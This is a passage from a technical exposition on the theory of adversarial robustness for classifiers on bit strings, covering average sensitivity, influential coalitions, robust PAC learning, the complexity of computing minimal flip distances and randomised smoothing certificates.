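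For majority on three bits, each squared coefficient is ¼. Three terms have one variable and one term has three, so the average sensitivity is 3 · ¼ + 3 · ¼ = 1.5. A direct count gives the same value, since six of the eight strings have two sensitive bits and the other two have none.

The squared coefficients always add up to 1, so the average sensitivity is a weighted average of the terms' lengths and is at most deg(f). Parity on n bits meets this bound because its only term has length n.

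The average sensitivity of a threshold classifier on n bits is far below n. *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009) notes that the influence of bit i in a threshold classifier is the absolute value of its coefficient f̂(i). The squares of these n influences add up to at most 1, so their sum, which is the average sensitivity, is at most √n. O'Donnell gives the exact maximum for monotone functions on an odd number of bits, which majority attains at about √(2n/π). The same maximum applies to every threshold classifier, since exchanging 0 and 1 in the bits with negative weights makes it monotone. On 101 bits, the average sensitivity of a threshold classifier is therefore at most 8.04, compared with 101 for parity.

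A function that outputs 1 with probability p has average sensitivity at least 4p(1 − p). For a balanced function this lower bound is 1, and only a dictator or its negation attains it.

### Low average sensitivity does not mean robust

Among balanced monotone functions on an odd number of bits, majority has the highest average sensitivity and the largest mean flip distance, and the dictator has the lowest of both. Majority's average sensitivity comes entirely from the few strings where the vote is closest, while the dictator has one sensitive bit at every string.

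Average sensitivity measures vulnerability to random errors. Flipping one randomly chosen bit of a random string changes the output with probability equal to the average sensitivity divided by n. On 101 bits, this probability is 8% for majority and 1% for the dictator function. But an attacker who can choose which bit to flip can always change the dictator function's output with one flip.

For balanced classifiers, low average sensitivity rules out a large typical flip distance. *Small Influential Coalitions in [0,1]ⁿ via the Junta Theorem* (Friedgut, 2026) uses a theorem that Friedgut proved in 1998. By this theorem, if a classifier f has average sensitivity K, some function g that reads at most e^(cK/ε) bits agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of strings, where c is a constant.

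An attacker can use this by changing only the bits that g reads. If f is balanced, g outputs 1 on about half of the settings of these bits. For at least one of those settings, f also outputs 1 on all but a fraction of roughly 2ε of the settings of the other bits. Copying that setting into a random input therefore almost always makes f output 1, and another setting does the same for output 0. The attack flips at most e^(cK/ε) bits, however long the input is. So if most inputs to a balanced classifier are at least r flips from the other answer, its average sensitivity must grow at least in proportion to log r.

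### Choosing the bits before seeing the input

A weaker attacker must choose the positions in advance and use the same ones for every input, like a malware author who adds the same features to every app. The mathematics comes from collective coin flipping, which Ben-Or and Linial introduced in the 1980s. Each of n players is supposed to announce a random bit, and a function of all the bits decides the outcome, but a coalition of dishonest players waits to see the others' bits before choosing its own. If the function is monotone, waiting doesn't help, because announcing all 1s is always the best way to get output 1.

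For majority, an attacker who can't see the input still needs to fix only on the order of √n bits, as Filmus (2025) shows in *Introduction to Boolean Analysis (ECOPRO)*. On 784 bits, an attacker who sees the input can make the output 1 on 99% of strings with at most about 33 flips. An attacker who can't see it has to fix about 64 bits at 1, though roughly half of those would have been 1 anyway.

The difference can be much larger. The tribes function divides the bits into groups, called tribes, and outputs 1 if at least one tribe consists entirely of 1s. With 112 tribes of seven bits, it outputs 1 with probability 58%. The last two columns of the table show how many bits an attacker must fix in advance to get the stated output on at least 99% of strings.

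| Function on 784 bits | Average sensitivity | Mean flip distance | Fixed bits for output 1 | Fixed bits for output 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 22.3 | 11.7 | 64 | 62 |
| Tribes | 5.1 | 1.3 | 7 | 111 |

An attacker who sees the input can nearly always change the output from 0 to 1 by flipping the only 0 in some tribe, or from 1 to 0 by flipping one bit in each of the one or two tribes that are all 1s. An attacker who doesn't see the input must set a bit to 0 in almost every tribe to get output 0, but can get output 1 by setting all seven bits of one tribe to 1.

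A coalition's power over parity depends on whether it can see the other bits before choosing its own. A coalition that sees them needs to control only one bit to decide the outcome, while one that must choose in advance can fix 783 of the 784 bits and still leave the parity equally likely to be 0 or 1, because the last bit is uniformly random.

### The Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem

A balanced function has average sensitivity at least 1, so some bit has influence at least 1/n. In 1988, Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved that some bit always has influence of order at least (log n)/n. Filmus gives a proof in which c is a small constant:

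1. If the average sensitivity is at least c · log n, some bit has at least its average share, c · (log n)/n.
2. If the average sensitivity is lower, the Fourier expansion consists mostly of short terms. Since the average sensitivity is a weighted average of their lengths, terms with at most d = 2c · log n variables carry at least half of the total of the squared coefficients.
3. For each bit i, consider the sum of the terms that contain xᵢ. It takes only the values −1, 0 and 1, and it is nonzero on a share of strings equal to the bit's influence, Infᵢ. A function that is rarely nonzero cannot consist mostly of short terms. More precisely, the squared coefficients of its terms with at most d variables add up to at most 3ᵈ · Infᵢ^(3/2).
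4. Adding this up over all bits must give at least ½, by step 2. If every influence were tiny, the total would be too small. With c small enough, some influence has to be of order 1/√n or more, which is far above (log n)/n.

The tribes function shows that the theorem is optimal up to a constant factor. With tribes of about log₂ n − log₂ log₂ n bits, the function is nearly balanced and every bit has influence of order (log n)/n.

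The theorem also provides a way to build a coalition. For a monotone function, fixing a bit at 1 raises the probability of output 1 by half the bit's influence. An attacker can fix the most influential bit at 1, then repeat this on the function that remains. Each step adds at least order (log n)/n to the probability, so order n/log n bits are enough to raise it from ½ to 99%. Fixing bits at 0 does the same for output 0. For functions that are not monotone, a coalition of the same order exists, but the attacker must see the other bits before choosing the coalition's values.

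### Functions that resist coalitions

Ajtai and Linial showed in *The influence of large coalitions* (1993) that some functions resist coalitions nearly this large: for any δ > 0, there are almost balanced functions for which no coalition of up to order n/log² n bits can change the probability of either output by more than δ. They proved only that such functions exist. *Resilient functions* (2024) gives explicit circuits with three layers of gates that resist coalitions of the same order, with a bias that shrinks as n grows, whereas earlier equally resistant explicit constructions had constant bias.

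The right order for fixed sets of positions is still unknown. *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani, September 2026) still gives a lower bound of n/log² n and an upper bound of n/log n for bits. For long inputs, both are far above the √n flips that an attacker who sees the input needs. A classifier can therefore withstand every fixed set of n/log² n positions and still have an adversarial example within order √n flips of almost every input.

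The upper bound applies only when both outputs are common. *Influential Coalitions for Boolean Functions I* (2024) constructs functions where output 1 is exponentially rare and stays so even when the attacker controls nearly half the bits.

When each position holds one of many symbols instead of a bit, a small coalition may be able to force only one of the two outputs. Suppose each of n positions holds a random number from 0 to n − 1, and the output is 1 if none of them is 0, which has a probability of about 37%. Setting any single position to 0 forces output 0, but a coalition with a vanishing share of the positions cannot noticeably raise the probability of output 1, because all the other positions must still be nonzero.

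In 2004, Friedgut conjectured that a small coalition can always force at least one of the outputs. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved this for any number of symbols, with coalitions of order n/√(log n). Their attacker first tries to force output 0, fixing one position after another as long as each makes output 0 noticeably more likely. If this stalls before output 0 is nearly certain, no remaining position has much influence towards 0, and they prove that a small coalition can then force output 1. Friedgut's 2026 paper lowers the bound to order n/(ε · log n), where ε is the allowed probability of failure. For constant ε, this matches the Kahn–Kalai–Linial bound for bits. ChatGPT-6 Astra found this shorter proof after Friedgut suggested which tools to try.

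## Can a classifier learn from examples to withstand bit flips?

The √n limit of the previous section doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors. But a classifier is usually learned from a finite set of examples, which may not determine the true rule well enough.

In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard model of learning, which Valiant introduced in 1984, the true rule c belongs to a known class, such as all ANDs of some of the n bits. The learner receives random strings from a distribution D, each with its true label, and outputs a classifier h. The learner succeeds if h mislabels at most a small fraction ε of new strings from D.

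Robust learning adds an attacker who may change up to k bits of each new string. Gourdeau and colleagues use the error-region definition of a successful attack, under which the robust risk of h is the probability that, for a random x from D, h is wrong on some string within k flips of x. The learner must keep this risk below ε using at most polynomially many examples in n. The training data are clean, and the attacker acts only after training. Gourdeau (2023) calls this an evasion attack in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*.

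This definition makes the task hard because h must be right on altered strings that D may almost never produce. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the learner knows the required answer near each example because it is the example's own label. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro used this to prove that every class with finite VC dimension, the usual condition for ordinary learning, is also robustly learnable under the corrupted-instance definition. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that the method does not work when h must be right on the altered string itself, because that string's correct label may differ from the example's.

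### One flip and an awkward distribution

Suppose that every app has either both of the first two features or neither, and that the true rule is a dictator on bit 1 or on bit 2. Both rules fit every example, so a learner can't tell them apart however much data it has. It can pick either rule and make no errors on unaltered apps. But if an attacker flips bit 1 of any app, the two rules give the altered string different labels, so the learned classifier h must be wrong under one of them. If a fair coin toss picks the true rule, the average robust risk is therefore at least ½.

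Gourdeau and colleagues proved that for any nontrivial class of functions, no learner can succeed on all distributions with polynomially many examples, even if the attacker can flip only one bit. The trivial classes are those that contain a single function or two functions that differ on every string.

To see why, take two rules in the class that agree on one string and differ on another, and change the first string into the second one bit at a time. One of these flips must lead from a string z where the rules agree to a neighbour where they differ. Let D produce strings that almost always match z on the bits that the rules use. A sample of polynomial size is then likely to contain only strings on which the rules agree, but an attacker needs just one flip to reach a string where they differ.

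The distribution in this proof is contrived, so the theorem leaves open whether learning is possible on more natural data.

### Ten flips against 363,000 examples

Learning to withstand bit flips becomes difficult even on uniformly random strings once the attacker can flip more bits. Suppose the attacker can flip up to ten bits and there are two possible rules, each the AND of 20 bits, with no bits in common.

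A random string satisfies each of these ANDs with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. With probability about ½, both ANDs output 0 on every string in a sample of 363,000. Every label is then 0, so the learner cannot determine which of the two ANDs produced the labels.

In a typical string, about half of the 20 bits in each AND are 1. In 59% of strings, a given AND has at least ten 1s, so ten flips are enough to satisfy it. In 83% of strings, this is true of at least one of the two ANDs. The flips don't change the other AND's bits, so the two rules disagree on the altered string, and h is wrong under one of them.

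If a coin toss picks the true rule, the average robust risk is therefore at least 41% when the sample contains only 0s, and at least 20% across all samples. Ordinary learning is trivial here, however, because a classifier that always outputs 0 is wrong on one string in a million.

With k flips, the same argument works for two ANDs of 2k bits each. Each additional flip adds two bits to each AND, which makes strings that satisfy it four times rarer.

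| Flips allowed (k) | Bits in each AND | Sample size at which both ANDs output 0 throughout with probability ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 355 |
| 10 | 20 | 363,000 |
| 15 | 30 | 372 million |
| 20 | 40 | 381 billion |

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*, proved that for any constant κ below 2 and long enough inputs, a robust learner needs at least

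2^(κk)

examples. If k is log₂ n, this is n^κ, which is still a polynomial. If k grows faster than log n, it eventually exceeds every polynomial. The bound also applies to every larger class that contains these ANDs, including all threshold classifiers. An earlier bound by Diochnos and colleagues had an exponent of order k²/n, so it gave no information until k reached about √n.

The learner lacks information about the rule. If it could ask for the label of any string, it could find the AND exactly with n questions. It would start from the all-ones string, which always has label 1, and set one bit at a time to 0 to see whether the label changes.

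### Rules that can be learned robustly

Parity is the function most sensitive to bit flips, but it is robustly learnable against any number of them under the uniform distribution. The parities of two different sets of bits disagree on half of all strings. A learner that outputs a parity with an error rate below ½ must therefore have found the right one, which is also correct on every altered string.

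The result extends to log-Lipschitz distributions, in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor α. Each bit then has probability at least 1/(1 + α) of being 0, and at least the same probability of being 1, whatever the other bits are. For the uniform distribution, α is 1.

Gourdeau and colleagues showed that decision lists are also learnable under these distributions, if the attacker can flip at most order log n bits. A decision list is a chain of rules such as "if bit 3 is 1, output 0; otherwise, if bit 7 is 0, output 1", and so on, with a default answer at the end. An AND is a decision list that outputs 0 at the first missing bit. For the uniform distribution, the proof goes as follows:

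1. Suppose h and c disagree on a string that triggers one of the first d rules in each list. At most 2d bits settle both answers, so the lists disagree on every string with the same values in those bits, which is at least a share 2^(−2d) of all strings. If the error rate of h is lower than that, no such string exists.
2. The attacker must then find a string that triggers none of the first d rules in one of the lists. This requires d particular bits to have particular values. In a random string, about half of them are wrong, and the attacker has to flip every wrong one.
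3. For d = 32, only 2.5% of strings have at most ten wrong bits. Counting both lists, an attacker with ten flips succeeds on at most 5% of strings.

The learner therefore needs only a very low ordinary error rate, not a special training method. Since d has to grow only in proportion to log n, that error rate is one over a polynomial in n, and the standard algorithm for decision lists reaches it with polynomially many examples. That number can still be impractically large. For d = 32, the error rate must be below 2⁻⁶⁴, which would take something like 10¹⁹ examples.

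In 2022, Gourdeau and colleagues extended the result to lists in which each rule may test up to w bits at once, for any fixed w. The usual method of treating each combination of w bits as a new feature fails, because one flip can change many of these features. The proof instead uses sets of conditions to describe the strings on which h and c disagree. Each condition involves at most w bits, and all the conditions in a set must hold. If many of the conditions in a set have no bits in common, a random string violates a good share of them, and the attacker needs a separate flip to satisfy each one. Otherwise, every condition involves at least one bit from a small group. Trying all values for that group leaves conditions on at most w − 1 bits, and the argument repeats. The number of examples is a polynomial in 1/ε whose degree is of order 8^w · (1 + α)^(2w²). For w = 2 and the uniform distribution,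 that expression equals 16,384.

Real data may also be far from log-Lipschitz. The average Android app has 48 of 545,333 features, so some feature must occur in at most one app in 11,361, and α would have to be at least 11,360. A log-Lipschitz distribution must also give every possible string a positive probability, including combinations of features that no working app has.

Under the uniform distribution, every class studied so far that is learnable in the ordinary sense is also learnable against log n flips. The 2022 paper left open whether this holds for every class, and named threshold classifiers as the natural next case.

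Robust learning may take too much computation even when there is enough data. Gourdeau and colleagues start with a rule that is computationally hard to learn from examples, such as one built from cryptography. They replace each input bit with 2k + 1 copies and append the correct label as one extra bit. An ordinary learner can read the label from the extra bit, but flipping that bit then makes its answer wrong. An attacker with k flips cannot change the majority in any group of copies, so the examples contain all the information a robust learner needs. But to use that information, the learner would have to solve the original hard problem.

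### Asking about strings near the examples

*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* shows that a learner can still need exponentially many examples and queries when it can ask for the labels of strings close to its examples. The proof uses ANDs that may require some bits to be 0 and others to be 1, which gives 2^(2k) possible rules on the same 2k bits. A string with label 0 rules out only one of these rules. Under the uniform distribution, the learner needs at least 2ᵏ examples and 2^(k−1) queries, even if it can query strings at any distance from its examples.

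A stronger kind of query, which the paper calls a local equivalence query, does help. The learner submits its current classifier h and one of its examples, and learns whether h is right on every string within λ flips of that example. If not, it receives a string on which h is wrong. How much the query helps depends on how λ compares with k, the number of bits the attacker can flip.

If λ is smaller than k, every learner still fails on some distributions. Suppose every example is the all-zeros string, and the true rule is either the AND of the first k bits or the AND of the first k + 1 bits. Both rules output 0 on every string within k − 1 flips of the examples, so no query can distinguish them. An attacker with k flips can set the first k bits to 1, producing a string on which the two rules give different outputs.

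If λ equals k, the learner can learn ANDs robustly under any distribution. It starts with an AND of 2n requirements that no string can meet, because every bit must be both 0 and 1. For each example with label 1, the learner removes the requirements that the example violates. Its current AND, h, always keeps the requirements of the true rule, so h can err only by outputting 0 where the answer is 1. Each counterexample therefore lets the learner remove at least one more requirement. With m examples, the learner makes at most m + 2n queries, and m has to grow only in proportion to n. A similar result holds for threshold classifiers with small whole-number weights.

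These queries are an idealised form of adversarial training, in which a simulated attacker supplies altered examples during training. The result for λ < k means that training against an attacker weaker than the real one does not guarantee robustness on arbitrary data. The simulated attacker also needs the true labels of the strings it alters, which are usually unknown.

### Learning classifiers with a small boundary volume

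Researchers have also studied how to learn classifiers that give stable answers on inputs made of real numbers. The boundary volume of a classifier at radius r is the probability that a random input lies within distance r of an input with the other answer. On bit strings, the corresponding quantity is the share of inputs with flip distance at most r. A classifier that always gives the same answer has boundary volume 0, so the learner must also keep the error rate low. The robust risk under the corrupted-instance definition is at most the error rate plus the boundary volume.

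For real inputs, a threshold classifier on a weighted sum is called a halfspace, because its boundary is a flat surface that cuts the space in two. If the d numbers are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the halfspace's boundary volume is at most about 0.8r, whatever d is. A change of length 0.1 can therefore alter the answer on at most 8% of inputs.

The standard algorithm for learning halfspaces from data with some wrong labels fits a polynomial of degree about 1/ε² and applies a cut-off. The resulting classifier need not be a halfspace, and it can be fragile. For example, the sign of the product of 100 coordinates behaves like parity, because it changes whenever one of them crosses zero. On 55% of inputs, at least one coordinate is within 0.01 of zero.

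Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, repaired this for a family of bell-shaped distributions that includes the normal one. Their classifier has an error rate within order ε of the best halfspace's and a boundary volume of order r + ε. They add three steps to the standard algorithm:

- While fitting the polynomial, they require that small random changes to the input rarely matter.
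- They divide the space into a few slabs and choose a separate cut-off for each, so that accuracy and stability hold together.
- At each input, they sample nearby points and reverse the answer if nearly all of them get the other one. This removes small islands where an attacker could find a different answer.

For halfspaces, the running time is about d^(1/ε²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, which is the same as for the best known method without robustness. The exponent is around 100 at ε = 0.1, so the algorithm is impractical.

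Removing islands can also destroy a correct answer. If the true rule outputs 1 only in a band much narrower than r, the last step erases the band. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) uses a different method that works for much richer rules. The benchmark is the best classifier whose boundary volume is at most Kr at every radius r. The constant K is of order 1 for halfspaces and balls, √(log m) for intersections of m halfspaces, and at most order d^(1/4) for convex sets. For normally distributed inputs, the algorithm outputs a classifier with an error rate within ε of the benchmark's and a boundary volume of order Kr. Its running time is about d^(K²/ε²) when Kr is at most of order ε, and about d^(K²/ε⁴) in general, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

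Penalising the polynomial directly for varying within distance r of the training inputs would require finding its highest and lowest values there, which is NP-hard. Lange and colleagues instead give the polynomial an extra variable a, which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed. At a = 0 the polynomial is the classifier's score at x, and its values at a = r and a = −r are upper and lower limits on the score anywhere within distance r of x. These limits are valid if the polynomial always rises at least as fast in a as it changes in any direction of x, a condition that an algorithm can impose approximately during training. If the cut-off lies outside the two limits, no change of length r can alter the answer, so the algorithm keeps the average gap between them small.

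The guarantee depends on the distribution of inputs. If we assume nothing about that distribution, the inputs could be exponentially many points that are all far apart. For every labelling of these points, some robust classifier fits it, so a learner would have to see exponentially many of them.

### Corrupted training data

"Robust learning" can also mean learning from training data that an adversary has corrupted. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that does this for threshold classifiers on uniformly random bit strings. If an adversary has replaced a share η of the training examples, the algorithm's error rate is at most a fixed power of η, plus ε, and its running time is polynomial in the number of bits and 1/ε. When only the labels are corrupted, the proof gives a power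 of just 1/25. With 1% of the labels wrong, the bound is then 0.83 plus ε, so it is useful only when corruption is extremely rare.

This guarantee covers only unaltered test inputs. When the true rule is an AND of 20 bits, a classifier that always outputs 0 easily meets the guarantee, but an attacker who can flip up to ten bits can make it wrong on most strings.

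## Can the smallest number of flips be computed for a given model?

A trained classifier is a fixed function, so r(x) has a definite value at every input. The obvious way to find it is to try all single flips, then all pairs, and so on until the output changes. On an image of 784 black and white pixels, this takes 784 trials for single flips, about 307,000 for pairs and about 16 billion for sets of four. Much faster methods exist for some kinds of model, but probably not for others.

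### Threshold classifiers and single trees

In a threshold classifier, flipping a feature with weight w from 1 to 0 lowers the score by w, and flipping it from 0 to 1 raises the score by w. Suppose a detector with six features outputs 1 when its score exceeds 0, and the input is 111000.

| Bit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −2 | 6 |
| Value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
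| Drop in score if flipped | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | −6 |

The score is 10, so the attacker must lower it by at least 10. The two largest drops, 5 and 4, add up to only 9. Adding the next largest, 3, brings the total to 12, so r(x) = 3. Flipping bits 1, 2 and 4 gives 001100, which has a score of −2.

Taking the largest drops first always gives the smallest number of flips. Each bit contributes to the score separately, so k flips lower it by the sum of their drops. If the k largest drops are not enough, no other k flips are. The method also works for an attacker who may only add features. Here that leaves bits 4 and 5, whose drops add up to 6, which is not enough to evade the detector.

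Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) show in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that computing the exact flip distance takes time proportional to the size of the model. It is therefore easy to compute even for DREBIN, which has more than a million features.

A single decision tree is just as easy. A string reaches a leaf exactly when it has the required value at every bit tested on the way there. To move x to that leaf, the attacker needs to flip only the tested bits that have the wrong value. So r(x) is the smallest number of such bits over all leaves with the other answer.

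The same idea works for a decision diagram, which is like a tree except that branches may merge, provided that no path tests the same bit twice. Each leaf with the other answer has the value 0, and each leaf with the current answer has the value ∞. The remaining values are computed from the bottom up. At each node, one branch agrees with x and the other requires a flip, so the node's value is either the first branch's value or the second branch's value plus one, whichever is smaller. The value at the top is r(x).

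Finding the smallest certificate can be much harder than finding the smallest attack. Sorting the bits solves both problems for threshold classifiers, but Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest certificate for a decision tree is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast method for always finding one would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The hitting-set duality does not help, because it relates the complete lists of minimal attacks and minimal certificates, and these lists can be exponentially long.

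### Networks with several layers

For neural networks with more than one layer, finding r(x) is itself NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues studied networks in which each neuron adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With inputs of 0 or 1, such a neuron can compute NOT x as max(0, 1 − x) and the AND of m bits as max(0, x₁ + … + xₘ − (m − 1)). A network can therefore compute any logical formula, using a number of neurons proportional to the formula's length.

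The proof uses a well-known NP-complete problem called vertex cover. Given some points with lines between certain pairs of them, the task is to choose as few points as possible so that every line has a chosen point at one end or both. Represent each point by a bit, and build a network that outputs 1 if every line has at least one end whose bit is 1. For four points joined in a square, the network computes

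(x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₂ OR x₃) AND (x₃ OR x₄) AND (x₄ OR x₁).

The output is 0 at the all-zeros string, and to flip it the attacker has to turn on a set of points that covers every line. So r(x) is the size of the smallest such set, which is 2 for the square. A fast method for computing r(x) would also solve vertex cover.

The functions in this proof are monotone, so ruling out features that count in favour of both answers does not make the problem easy. Certificates for the all-zeros string are also tiny, because fixing the two ends of any one line at 0 guarantees the output. A network needs only a few layers to compute these functions, but depth can still matter. Barceló and colleagues show that, under an unproved assumption about complexity classes, the problem is harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of six when the number of flips is small and the weights have few digits.

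### Sums of trees

Many practical classifiers add up the numbers given by hundreds of decision trees and output 1 if the total exceeds a cut-off. The method for a single tree fails here because the best leaves in two trees may require opposite values of the same bit.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) that, for a sum of trees, it is NP-complete to decide whether any input gets the other answer. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of yes/no variables meets all of m conditions, each of the form "a or b or not c". For each condition they build a small tree that gives 1 if the condition holds and −m if it fails. If all the conditions hold, the total is m. If even one fails, the total is at most (m − 1) − m = −1. Some input therefore gets a positive total exactly when all the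 conditions can be met at once. The smallest number of flips, r(x), is finite only if some input gets the other answer. Since that is hard to decide, no fast method can guarantee even a rough estimate of r(x) for every sum of trees, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution.

These results describe the hardest models, and trained models may be easier. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore wrote the search for the smallest attack as an integer program, which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. For binary features, it has these parts:

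- a variable for each bit, equal to 0 or 1, and a variable for each leaf, equal to 1 if the altered input reaches it
- constraints that select exactly one leaf in each tree and make it agree with the bits
- a constraint that the values of the selected leaves add up to the other side of the cut-off
- the number of changed bits, which the solver minimises.

Further constraints can rule out impossible inputs, for example by requiring that exactly one of several mutually exclusive features is present. A solver fixes some variables, computes a lower bound on the number of flips needed however the rest are set, and drops the branch if that bound is no lower than the fewest flips found so far. If the search finishes, the answer is the exact minimum.

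Kantchelian and colleagues tested this on classifiers that tell handwritten 2s from 6s in greyscale images of 784 pixels. The solver found the smallest attacks on 100 test images for two models, one with 1,000 trees and one with 80. Both were about as accurate as a neural network, with error rates of 0.25% or less, but they were the easiest models to fool by every measure of distance.

They then trained a third model on more than 11 million altered images, each with up to 28 changed pixels. The search was still running on this model after a day, so they reported the best attacks found within an hour. By that measure, the model resisted changes to a few pixels better than any other in the comparison. But an unfinished search gives only an upper bound on r(x), so part of the apparent gain may come from attacks the solver missed. The training also made the model easier to fool with slight changes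 spread over many pixels, a kind of attack that does not exist for black and white images.

### Counting flip distances for every input at once

In a binarised neural network, each neuron is a threshold classifier that outputs 0 or 1. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) describes two exact ways to find the smallest number of input bits that must change to flip such a network's output.

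One method is to write a logical formula requiring that x′ differ from x in at most k bits and that the network give x′ the other answer. A satisfiability solver either finds such an x′, which is an attack, or proves that none exists, which is a guarantee for x. Binary search over k finds r(x) on 256 bits in about eight solver runs.

The other way is to convert the whole network into a decision diagram. This is easy for a single neuron with whole-number weights. The diagram checks the neuron's inputs in a fixed order and tracks only the running total, so paths with the same total can merge. If the absolute values of the weights and the cut-off add up to W, a neuron with n inputs needs at most on the order of nW nodes. Real-valued weights have to be rounded, and keeping more digits takes more memory. For single neurons that tell 0s from 1s in images of 256 pixels, two digits of precision gave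 98.6% accuracy, but with five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory.

A program then combines the neurons' diagrams into one for the whole network. Shi and colleagues use sentential decision diagrams, which are more compact than ordinary decision diagrams. The combined diagram can still be exponentially large, but if it is small enough to store, a program can use it to answer questions about all 2²⁵⁶ possible images.

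Their algorithm for flip distances removes one layer of inputs at a time:

1. Let h₁ be the set of strings with output 1.
2. Let h₂ be the set of strings in h₁ whose neighbours are all in h₁ too. No single flip changes the output at these strings, so their flip distance is at least 2.
3. Continue in the same way, so that hₖ contains the strings with output 1 and a flip distance of at least k.
4. Count the strings in each set. The number with flip distance exactly k is the size of hₖ minus the size of hₖ₊₁.

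For majority on five bits, h₁ has 16 strings, h₂ has the six with at least four ones, and h₃ has only 11111. Ten strings with output 1 therefore have flip distance 1, five have flip distance 2, and one has flip distance 3. Running the algorithm on the opposite function gives the flip distances for strings with output 0.

Shi and colleagues trained two networks to tell handwritten 1s from 2s in black-and-white 16 × 16 pixel images. Both networks had a 7 × 7 grid of neurons, followed by a 3 × 3 grid and a single output neuron. They differed only in their random starting weights.

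| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Size of the diagram | 3,653 | 440 |
| Mean flip distance, all 2²⁵⁶ images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Largest flip distance, all images | 27 | 13 |
| Mean flip distance, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The accuracies are close, but network A's mean flip distance over all images is more than three times network B's. On real digits, the gap is much smaller. The large gap over all images is probably due in part to network A rarely giving one of its two answers. By Harper's theorem, a balanced classifier on 256 bits has a mean flip distance of at most about 6.9, and a mean of 11.77 is possible only if one answer occurs on fewer than a tenth of all images. Since r(x) ≤ s(f), network A's largest flip distance also implies a weakness, because there must be some image where changing any one of at least 27 pixels changes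 the answer.

Counting over all inputs is harder in theory than finding the smallest attack on one input, so satisfiability solvers can handle larger networks than this method.

### Guarantees from random flips

Another approach is to build a new classifier whose answer provably changes slowly as bits of the input change. In randomised smoothing, the new classifier makes many copies of the input x and flips each bit of each copy with a small probability β. It then runs the original classifier on all the copies and outputs the more common answer.

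Let q be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the less common answer, and suppose the attacker changes one bit of x. For any string z, turning the altered input into z takes one random flip more or one fewer than before. This makes z at most (1 − β)/β times as likely as it was. The less common answer therefore gets at most a share q(1 − β)/β of the votes after the attack, and the output cannot change if

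q < β / (2(1 − β)).

With β = 0.2, changing one bit can at most quadruple the minority's share of the votes, so the output is safe from a one-bit attack if that share is below 12.5%. This limit cannot be improved without more information about the original classifier, because all the minority votes might come from copies in which bit 1 was flipped, and changing bit 1 of the input would make each of those copies exactly four times as likely.

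For k changed bits, the same argument gives a factor of 4ᵏ, which is too pessimistic for larger k. A string becomes 4ᵏ times as likely only if it has the attacker's values in all k changed positions. After the attack, only a share 0.8ᵏ of the copies have all k of these values. This share is less than half when k is 4 or more, so to win the vote the minority answer would also need copies whose probability rose by less.

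*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) turns this into an algorithm. The algorithm sorts the noisy strings by how much more likely the attack makes them, then gives the minority answer to strings from the top of the list down until that answer has half of the votes. The total probability of those strings before the attack is the limit on q. The limits for β = 0.2 are as follows.

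| Changed bits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority share must be below | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.78% | 0.73% | 0.30% | 0.10% |

These limits do not depend on the length of the input, because the noise in the unchanged bits is the same before and after the attack. In practice, q must be estimated by sampling, and Lee and colleagues used 100,000 copies and a confidence level of 99.9%. Even if all the copies get the same answer, q could be as high as about 0.007%, so at this noise level the method can guarantee at most nine flips.

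On handwritten digits with black and white pixels, the mean guaranteed flip distance was 3.46. The smoothed network's answer was correct and guaranteed against one flip for 92.1% of test images, against two flips for 77.4%, three for 53.9%, four for 52.4% and seven for 9.7%. Lee and colleagues also tried every possible attack with one or two flips, and the answers withstood one flip on 95.4% of images and two on 92.6%. The guarantee is therefore nearly exact for one flip but misses many images that are safe against two.

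An older method adds normally distributed noise to each pixel instead of flipping it. Its guarantee averaged only 1.80 flips for the same smoothed network and 2.38 for a network trained with such noise. Lee and colleagues' method also works on inputs with more than two values per position. On ImageNet, a collection of colour photographs in 1,000 classes, it guaranteed a correct answer for 53.8% of images if any one of the 150,528 colour values was changed, and for 17.6% if any seven were changed.

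Knowing the original classifier's structure allows stronger guarantees. For a decision tree that tests each feature at most once, Lee and colleagues could calculate the worst possible vote exactly. On molecules described by 1,024 bits, the exact result differed from the general bound by an average of 0.36 of the total vote for one flip and 0.40 for two.

All of these guarantees are for the smoothed classifier. The original may still change its answer after a single flip.

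### One input or every input

Solvers and smoothing give guarantees for one input at a time. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2025) argue that such results cannot show that a classifier is robust overall. Since r(x) ≤ s(f), every non-constant classifier has an input where one flip changes the output, but a test on selected inputs can miss all of these.

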